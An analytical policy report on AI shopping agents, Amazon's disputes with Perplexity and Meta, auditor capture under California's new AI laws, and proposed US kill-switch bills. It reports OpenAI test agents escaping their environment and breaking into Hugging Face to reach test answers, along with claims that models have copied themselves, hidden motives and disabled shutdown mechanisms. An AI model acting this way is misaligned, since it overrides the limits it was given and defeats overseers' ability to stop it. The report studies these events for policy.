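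Amazon competes with these agents. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amazon replaced its shopping assistant Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which appears by default in its search bar. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Buy for Me, an experimental Amazon agent that buys from other retailers on a customer's behalf. According to a report relayed in etailment's *Amazon plant Produktdatenbank aus fremden Shopdaten* (2026), an internal Amazon draft proposes collecting product data from other shops' websites to improve Alexa for Shopping. Amazon has not decided whether to do this.

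Amazon's security concerns could still be valid even if it also profits from excluding Comet. But its letter mixes security objections with commercial ones. Amazon objects that Comet may steal data, and also that it bypasses a carefully designed shopping experience and may not choose the best price. Perplexity could answer the security objection by fixing the fault, but it would find the commercial ones much harder to answer without making Comet shop the way Amazon prefers.

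### The rulings from March to December 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to Courthouse News. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal, Retail Insight Network reports.

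The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant worked. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool.

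The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which civil-liberties groups had argued that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools.

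But the judges did not give agents a general right to enter websites. They said that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker contacted the store directly, might be treated differently, and that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service, which bind the customer. In McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says such terms could expose people to legal risk for ordinary activities. He accepts that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need.

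On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, Constantin reports.

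At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, cut some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling only allows Amazon to try to prove those claims.

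### The block on Meta's Muse

On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, without needing a court order. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

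Amazon's terms require agents to include an identifying text in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. The rule is reasonable, but an honest agent has little reason to follow it if Amazon excludes every agent that does. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found that two days after the block on Muse began, Amazon's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may read, barred 99 named agents from the whole site, including one that Google uses for shopping. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) had already reported new rules against OpenAI's agents.

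The file is only a request, and many of the programs it lists collect data rather than shop, so it doesn't prove that Amazon would reject every shopping agent that identified itself. In the letter, Kaba also invites AI companies to talks, but asks them to respect whatever Amazon decides and sets no standard that would guarantee entry.

Muse also shows a difficulty for Denton's proposal. Meta says Muse's browsing appears as the user's own activity. If such an agent also paid with its owner's ordinary card, the bank might not know that the limits on agents applied.

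### Telling a fraud check from the exclusion of a rival

A packaging operator can block a competitor with the same controls it uses to block an agent with a forged identity. Five tests can help an outsider tell which it is doing.

| Test | What the packaging operator would do | Amazon's record |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | State what an agent must do to enter | Publishes a duty to identify agents, but its letter guarantees entry to none |
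| Reasons | Tell each excluded owner which rule its agent broke | Gave reasons for excluding Comet and Muse |
| Appeal | Let someone outside the company review the decision quickly | The courts took nine months to reach the August ruling |
| Equal treatment | Apply the same rules to its own agents | Runs rival agents, and its letter does not compare their security with Comet's |
| A second route | Let buyers and sellers use outside agents elsewhere | Other shops exist, but a blocked agent cannot reach Amazon's |

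Equal treatment is probably the most informative test, because an operator can write plausible rules and reasons for excluding almost anyone. An independent tester could give every agent the same 200 web pages with hidden instructions and count how many instructions each one followed. Suppose the operator allows at most four, its own agent follows seven and a rival's follows five. Excluding both would be consistent with a concern about security, but if the operator excluded only the rival, it would need to justify the difference.

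A rule that applies equally to every agent can still be unfair. If the packaging operator required every purchasing agent to display its advertisements, the rule would not hurt its own agent, but a rival built to ignore advertising would lose its main attraction. The reviewer would have to ask what harm each rule prevents and whether a milder rule would prevent it too.

A review should not slow the response to fraud. The operator could suspend a suspicious agent at once, give its owner the reason the same day, and lift the suspension after a week unless an outside reviewer agreed to extend it. An honest firm would have good reason to use this process, but a fraudster could not use it without revealing who owned the agent.

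A second route also limits how much a biased operator can demand, as in the example of the box manufacturer's $3,000. But an agent excluded for fraud could use it too, which is why sanctions authorities try to close such routes. If the packaging market had two operators, they could share a list of proven fraudsters and make all other decisions separately. They would need strong evidence for each entry, because a false entry would shut an honest seller out of both operators' systems.

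## Independent auditors and who pays them: California's licensed verifiers

Whoever provides an outside reviewer's money, staff and information gains some influence over the review. In September 2026, California enacted two laws on auditors of AI systems, both of which let an AI developer choose and pay its own auditor. Two months later, a state report recommended tighter control. Its proposals concern companies that develop AI models, but an agent market that wants an independent check on its operator would also have to decide who chooses and pays the auditor.

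### Why a small industry can capture its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can enrich an industry, for example by keeping out new competitors, and the industry can offer votes and money in return. Stigler argued that regulation therefore usually serves the industry it covers. The public may lose more than the industry gains, but each person loses so little that few have a reason to resist.

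Suppose ten manufacturers in the packaging market would together earn an extra $2 million a year if the operator ignored their matching price rises, and 5,000 buyers would together lose $2.5 million. Each manufacturer would gain $200,000, so it could sensibly spend $50,000 a year persuading the operator. Each buyer would lose $500, which would pay for perhaps an hour or two of a lawyer's time. The buyers could share a lawyer, but each would do better by letting the others pay.

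Stigler's theory is useful for identifying who will still be following an issue after the public loses interest, but it does not make capture inevitable. Within a decade of his paper, the US Congress deregulated airlines and trucking over the objections of many established firms.

### Influence without a bribe

Honest auditors can also come to favour the industry they audit. Few people understand advanced AI well enough to audit it, and they move between companies, research institutes and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out an earlier Californian AI law, reports that one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to the AI company Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the guide. But an auditor who hopes for a job at an AI company has a reason to stay on good terms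 with the industry, even without an offer.

Auditors also depend on companies for information and computing power. Hatheway (2026), in the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that companies manage much of the data an audit requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units companies use to charge for model use, and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. A company that funds an investigation this way could limit it by refusing further credits.

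The wish for repeat business is probably the most persistent influence on auditors. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which might otherwise stop working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assemblymember who wrote one of the new laws, has also warned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

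### Private regulators that compete

Some researchers would use competition to avoid a single captured regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies legal systems for AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one such plan in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it requires, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can secure those outcomes.
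3. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete on cost and develop their own methods.
5. The government checks their results and can withdraw a licence.

A private regulator could pay more than a government agency and adopt a new test without waiting for a legislature. Competition would also limit the damage from capture. A developer that captured the only agency would weaken oversight of the whole industry, but if it captured one of five private regulators, the other four could still oversee their own clients honestly, and the government could compare the five sets of results.

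But competition can also reward leniency. Suppose two regulators charge the same fee, but one demands $1 million of safety work a year and the other $200,000. A developer saves $800,000 a year by choosing the lenient one. As other developers do the same, the strict regulator has to relax its demands or lose its clients. The industry then gets weak oversight without anyone lobbying a regulator.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that this happens. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch, the third large agency. As Fitch gained market share, its two established rivals gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which bonds would default.

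Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's checks to prevent such a decline. Those checks would work best for harms that are common enough to count, such as car crashes, and poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a regulator oversees 20 developers for five years, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The regulator would still have about a 37% chance of a clean record (0.99^100). A regulator that cut each developer's annual risk to 0.1% would have about a 90% chance. A clean record would therefore do little to help the government tell the better regulator from the worse one. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require some of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

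### What California's two laws establish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. According to the statute in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements and criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending the status, which have to cover conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because a verifier that knows the weaknesses of several companies' models would be a valuable target for intruders.

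A verifier may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. This prohibits a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still hire someone else the next year after an unfavourable one, which is the pressure Saurous described. Verifiers must report changes in their funding each year, so an outsider might notice if a verifier depended heavily on a single client.

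The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that officials do not, and they may expose rules that would favour a rival. But all the companies benefit from cheap and undemanding audits, so their engineers are less likely to object to weak criteria.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Because the scheme is voluntary, industry support for the law is also hard to interpret. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said around the time Newsom's office announced the signing that the company would support the bill. A voluntary scheme would do little to burden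 OpenAI's smaller rivals with costly rules, which is the motive Stigler's theory might suggest.

An earlier version of SB 813 was closer to a regulatory market. The attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time, and a certificate from one of them would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators then reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide a case. The stronger protection would have given developers a good reason to seek audits, but also made a lenient auditor's certificate more valuable.

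AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises its main provisions:

- The agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029.
- From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit, which examines a company's internal controls for complying with state law, without registering.
- Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit, or retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing.
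- Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

The rule on jobs is weaker than the original proposal, which barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could start discussing a job with the company the day after signing the report. The longer ban would have reduced the temptation to go easy on a possible employer, but it might also have discouraged good researchers from becoming auditors.

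Later in September, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports new deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's SB 813 regulates the verifiers but does not require developers to use one.

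### The November advice on licences and assignment

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations on stronger rules. The Government Operations Agency produced them in November with advice from four experts, including Hadfield. The state's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts.

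| | SB 813 as signed | November advice |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a verifier | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Choice of verifier | The developer chooses | The state should consider assigning one |
| Payment | The developer may pay, whatever the result | Developers pay fees, with a surcharge to fund public computing |
| Penalty for a bad verifier | Loss of its designation | Loss of its licence |
| Information for the state | Annual reports on methods and funding, with some redactions | Unredacted findings |

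The advice on licences is firmer than the advice on assignment, which the state is only told to "consider". A licence would also matter more than a designation, because under the current laws a verifier that lost its designation could still work as an ordinary registered auditor. If every developer had to use a licensed verifier, a verifier could not do this work without a licence.

A simple calculation shows when that threat would be effective. Suppose an auditor has n clients of equal value, and a harsh report has a probability h of losing it the client concerned. If the state catches the auditor softening a report, it revokes the licence and the auditor loses all n clients. Softening the report pays if

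q < h / n,

where q is the probability that the state finds out. If h is 30% and the auditor has ten clients, softening pays only if q is below 3%. If it has one client, softening pays whenever q is below 30%. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist verifier might well have only one or two clients. The state might also hesitate to revoke a licence if nobody else could do the work, much as the Dutch government kept using some DigiNotar certificates after it had stopped trusting the company.

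The state would also need a way to catch verifiers that soften their reports. Under the proposals, verifiers would turn state standards into tests and send regulators their full findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators could then see whether a verifier had played down a problem in its conclusions, but not whether it had avoided a test that the model would fail.

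### Random assignment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different way to choose and pay auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

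A control group of 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed several things at once. Each factory got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit. Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

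Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny particles of soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. This difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work in both groups, so it did not come simply from using more honest people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

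This is strong evidence that choosing and paying one's own auditor can corrupt an audit. It is weaker evidence for random assignment alone, since central payment, repeated measurements and bonuses may each have contributed to the improvement. California's advice includes the option of having the state assign auditors, but its plan for a surcharge assumes that developers will keep paying them. California's audits could therefore improve less than Gujarat's did.

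AI audits are also harder to repeat than chimney measurements, because two competent evaluators may choose different tests for the same model and reach different conclusions. The state could instead test verifiers by planting dangerous behaviour in a model and counting how many find it. It could also commission a second full evaluation for a random sample of audits. If each evaluation cost $400,000, the value of the tokens used in METR's investigation, repeating one in five would add an average of $80,000 per audit.

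A later experiment by the same four economists suggests that not every decision should be random. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled inspections at some Gujarat factories, chosen at random. The extra visits did little to improve compliance, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits that officials had targeted themselves. An AI regulator could assign auditors to developers by lottery and let its experts decide which developers need the most frequent audits.

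### Assignment moves influence to the state

If California assigned auditors, a developer would no longer gain by pleasing its auditor in the hope of a soft report next year, and the auditor would have less reason to please the developer. Both would have more reason to please the state, because an official could send a demanding auditor to one company and a lenient one to another, or leave a troublesome auditor without work. A developer that wanted gentle treatment would lobby the assignment office, making it the single target that competition between private regulators was meant to avoid.

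The state also has its own interests. In the week California published its recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, Jefferson Public Radio reports. California elects its attorney general separately from the governor, and the recommendations do not let him choose auditors. OpenAI might still doubt that an auditor who depended on the state for future work could judge it impartially, and might fear that the auditor's findings would be used in the lawsuit. A governor who wanted to attract AI companies could create the opposite problem by discouraging harsh audits.

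A federal body would not avoid this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund them with fees from companies that opt in. It also warns that Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face the same pressure.

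A public lottery would remove much of the state's discretion over individual audits, as it did in Gujarat. Officials would still control who entered the lottery, because they would grant and revoke licences. They could publish the reasons for each decision and let auditors appeal to a court. Fixed-term licences would also help, if the state had to justify refusing to renew them.

### What an auditor of an agent network would need

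California's laws concern auditors of AI systems and models, and the November advice concerns companies that develop them. A developer's auditor might establish that a model resists hidden instructions and refuses requests to fix prices. That would be useful to the packaging market, but it would not show whether a thousand agents running on the model had gradually learned to match one another's prices.

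A new law would first have to say who must be audited. In the packaging market, the obvious choice is the operator. The law would also have to give the verifier access to the registry, the trading records and the reason for every suspension, and let it collect buyers' and sellers' own copies of their trades. Members outside California might refuse to hand over their copies unless they had agreed to do so when they joined.

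The verifier would also need different tests, because an audit of a model can't examine the overseer. It could send its own agents into a copy of the market, register some under false names, have others match prices, and record which ones the monitor caught. It could also file identical complaints against a large seller and a small one to see whether the operator treated them alike.

The operator should neither choose the verifier nor pay it directly. One alternative is to pay the verifier from a separate fund, financed by a small charge on every trade. If the market handled 20,000 trades a day and the verifier cost $2 million a year, the charge would be about 27 cents a trade. The largest manufacturers would contribute the most, so they should have no special say in how the fund is spent.

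Speed would be harder to arrange, because an annual audit cannot stop a cascade that lasts ten minutes. The verifier would need a continuous feed of data and a duty to raise the alarm. If it could also halt trading, it would become a second overseer that someone could break into or capture. It could instead alert whoever holds that power and check afterwards whether they had used it properly.

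## Proposed powers to shut down AI systems in the United States in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and they reached the solutions to the test in Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and called it unprecedented.

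Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) links the bill to the incident, but the draft is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident probably drew attention to the bill but did little to shape its wording. By November, legislators had introduced two more federal bills on emergency shutdowns, and a panel advising California's governor had recommended a state shutdown power.

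### A duty to build a switch and a power to order its use

A law can require a developer to build a shutdown mechanism and keep it working. It can also give an official the power to decide when the developer must use it. That power depends on the developer's duty, because a company can't obey a shutdown order it has no means of carrying out. If a law imposes only the duty, the company decides when to shut the system down.

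Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposes only a duty for developers to install a shutdown switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that his AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies in control of the switch. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican from New Jersey, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. Targeted News Service and ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* say only that Kean's bill would require developers to install a switch, so the other entries for the emergency-button bills below come from Kennedy's account of his own bill. The AI Kill Switch Act contains both the duty to install a switch and the power to shut systems down, and California's panel recommended both as separate measures.

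| | AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency-button bills | California panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must build the mechanism | Companies that offer models costing over $100 million in computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from them | Developers of advanced AI | Developers of large AI systems, who must also demonstrate that it works |
| Who may order its use | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company alone | State officials |
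| Trigger | A "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown | The company decides | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system |
| What stops | Anything from one account to the whole model | The AI system | The AI system |
| How long it lasts | No limit | The company decides | For the legislature to set |
| Review or appeal | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | No official order to appeal | For the legislature to set |
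| Status | Introduced 23 July | Senate fast track failed 16 September; House bill introduced 24 September | Recommended 18 November |

None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it by objecting. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. The legislation tracker PRIA still listed the AI Kill Switch Act as in committee in late August. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

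A state law may come sooner. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that plans for shutting down AI systems leave it "dangerously unclear" who would act, what the switch would stop and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act covers these points in the most detail.

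### When the Secretary could act

Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary may issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- the system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
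- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The condition based on deaths and damage can be met only after a disaster, while the one based on unintended goals has no minimum harm. If a hospital asked its purchasing agent for the strongest film and the agent kept looking for the cheapest, a literal reader could call that a loss of control. No sensible official would shut down a model over it, but an official who wanted a pretext could probably find one under this condition.

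The damage condition also suits a single AI system better than a network. Suppose agents in the packaging market run on three companies' models, and unintended price rises cost buyers $120 million. If each model accounts for $40 million, none reaches the threshold. The Secretary would then have to show that one model had pursued an unintended goal or hidden something, which would be difficult if each agent had simply learned that cutting prices was unprofitable.

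The Act might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. All four conditions exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested. The Secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A court might accept either argument. OpenAI's duty to report incidents to the government depends on the same definition, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

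The bill may also miss unreleased models. It covers companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, but a model still in the laboratory has no customers or revenue. The Secretary could widen the definitions when the department makes the yearly update the bill requires. Congress could fix the testing problem more simply by ending the testing exclusion once a system affects anyone outside the test.

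### From an order to an appeal

An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, such as suspending one account, cutting off users or shutting down the model.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable. It also preserves the model and its records, warns users where it can and confirms that it has acted.
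4. The department checks, for example by inspecting the company's offices.
5. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
6. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
7. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order, if it does so within 60 days of receiving it.

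A company might therefore wait seven days for its first answer, which would come from the official who issued the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order. The London Metal Exchange case took 20 months to reach its first judgment, and few AI companies could keep their customers through a shutdown that long.

The penalty for disobeying is up to $20 million a day, which would be least effective against the companies whose models have the most users. A company with $500 million a year in revenue from a model would lose about $1.4 million a day by shutting it down, so it would obey. But a company with more than $7.3 billion would lose more each day from a full shutdown than from the largest fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, and few large companies would openly defy a federal order.

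### Why there is no single button

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what an official could order someone to switch off. It compares an AI kill switch to the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. Unlike a refinery, where the owner controls the whole plant, an AI agent may depend on a model from one company, a data centre owned by another and a network owned by a third.

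Feldgoise and colleagues call these places to intervene "levels", and the people with technical control at each level "intervention owners". An owner at one level may have no connection with the company that developed the AI. At each level, the owner can act narrowly or broadly. The packaging market might have these options:

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
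| Market platform | The market operator | Suspend one seller's agent | Close the market |
| Model service | The model's developer | Block one customer | Shut down the model for everyone |
| Network | Network providers | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Data centre | The cloud provider | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole centre |

The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its developer can block the criminal's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to act together, and more bystanders will probably lose service.

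Feldgoise and colleagues write that before giving an order, an official needs to know where the incident is coming from, which measure or combination of measures would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how anyone will check that it worked. Most of this work has to happen before an emergency, because an official who does not know whom to call will lose time whatever her legal powers.

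The AI Kill Switch Act would apply mainly to the model service. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that it would not give the government direct access to developers' servers or create a universal switch. The Secretary could not order a cloud provider to disconnect a data centre unless the provider also qualified as a covered company under the bill. The Secretary also could not close a small agent market, although the bill could cover a large one that incorporated a costly model and earned at least $500 million from it.

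Models with public weights are even harder to stop. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the original developer cannot shut it down. The bill tells the Secretary to consider how companies release weights when updating the bill's definitions, but neither a new definition nor any of the bill's safeguards would shut down copies that people had already downloaded.

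### The case for an authority outside the developer

Even a developer that knows its model best may stop it too late. Suppose a three-day shutdown would cost the developer $15 million and its customers another $20 million. The developer estimates that, without the shutdown, there is a 5% chance the model will cause $1 billion in damage, of which it would have to pay $200 million. Its expected payment is $10 million, less than the $15 million it would lose by stopping, so it keeps the model running. But the total expected damage is $50 million, more than the shutdown's total cost of $35 million, so an official who counted all the costs would order the shutdown.

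A cautious Secretary might order too many shutdowns, because the public might blame the Secretary for a disaster that a shutdown could have prevented, while companies and their customers would bear most of the harm from an unnecessary one. California's panel would reduce this risk by letting officials step in only when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. This would give the people who understand the model the first chance to act, but someone would have to decide how long a company could delay before that counted as a refusal.

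Supporters also argue that emergencies leave no time to design a procedure. Lieu cites the Commerce Department's export-control directive of 12 June 2026, which led to the shutdown of Anthropic's two most powerful models. The government had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. According to Lieu, officials had to improvise with a trade rule that had no defined risk thresholds or milder measures.

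The June directive is good evidence for Lieu's view because it shows that the government can already take models offline. A law with stated conditions and a route to court could restrain that power. But the AI Kill Switch Act does not make its procedure the only way to take a model offline, so a future official who found its conditions inconvenient could use export controls again.

The argument from speed supports the duty to build a shutdown mechanism more than the government's power to order a shutdown. A mechanism that engineers have already built and tested saves time whoever decides to use it. A government order adds time, because officials first have to learn of the incident and establish the facts. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. California's panel would shorten the state's deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours,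 which is still far too slow for a cascade that lasts minutes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion.

A capable model might also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. The bill treats sabotage of a shutdown as grounds for an order, but an order to use the same switch would not help if the sabotage had worked. A second way to stop the model, at the data centre or on the network and outside the control of the model's software, would protect better, but the bill does not require one.

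### Opposition in Washington

Governor Newsom presented the panel's advice as a response to federal inaction, accusing President Trump of leaving AI regulation "up to the companies themselves". Newsom may run for president and has reason to exaggerate his differences with Trump. The June directive also shows that Trump's administration is willing to intervene against particular models, so it may be less opposed to using such power than to a law that sets out when and how to use it.

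A state shutdown power would not need the administration's support, but it could create conflicts with federal agencies. If California ordered a developer to stop a model that a federal agency relied on, the developer might have to disobey one of the two governments. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no rule for that case.

Thierer has a different objection, that companies might treat the legal minimum as proof of safety and stop competing to do better. He calls this "a false baseline of safety". The department would review the bill's shutdown requirements every year and could raise the minimum as technology improved, but the bill gives companies little reason to exceed it.

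The bill's thresholds partly address Paul's worry about search engines and prescription software, because they exclude small developers and models for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A doctor's practice would not have to build a switch, but its prescription software could still fail if it relied on a large company's model and that company used its switch.

### Political use of a halt

Suppose a developer has publicly criticised the government, and the Secretary announces that the developer's model has hidden an intention from a monitor and orders a shutdown. If the model earns $2 billion a year, the developer loses about $5.5 million in revenue a day, or about $490 million over 90 days. Even if it won in court, it might never recover its customers.

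The bill has several protections against this. The Secretary must identify a listed incident, consult two other officials and choose a proportionate response. Congress receives a report on each order, and a court can review the order. These protections would make it risky for an official to give an obviously invented reason. They would help less when the reason is disputed, because the Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, and information that companies submit to the department is exempt from freedom-of-information laws. That exemption protects trade secrets but makes it hard for journalists or rival experts to check the Secretary's claims.

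Companies would also have to be able to suspend any customer account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order such a suspension after a covered incident. The proportionality requirement should protect customers who had nothing to do with the incident, but only the company can use the bill's appeal procedure. A customer that lost its account, such as a newspaper or a packaging seller, would have to persuade the company to appeal or find another legal route.

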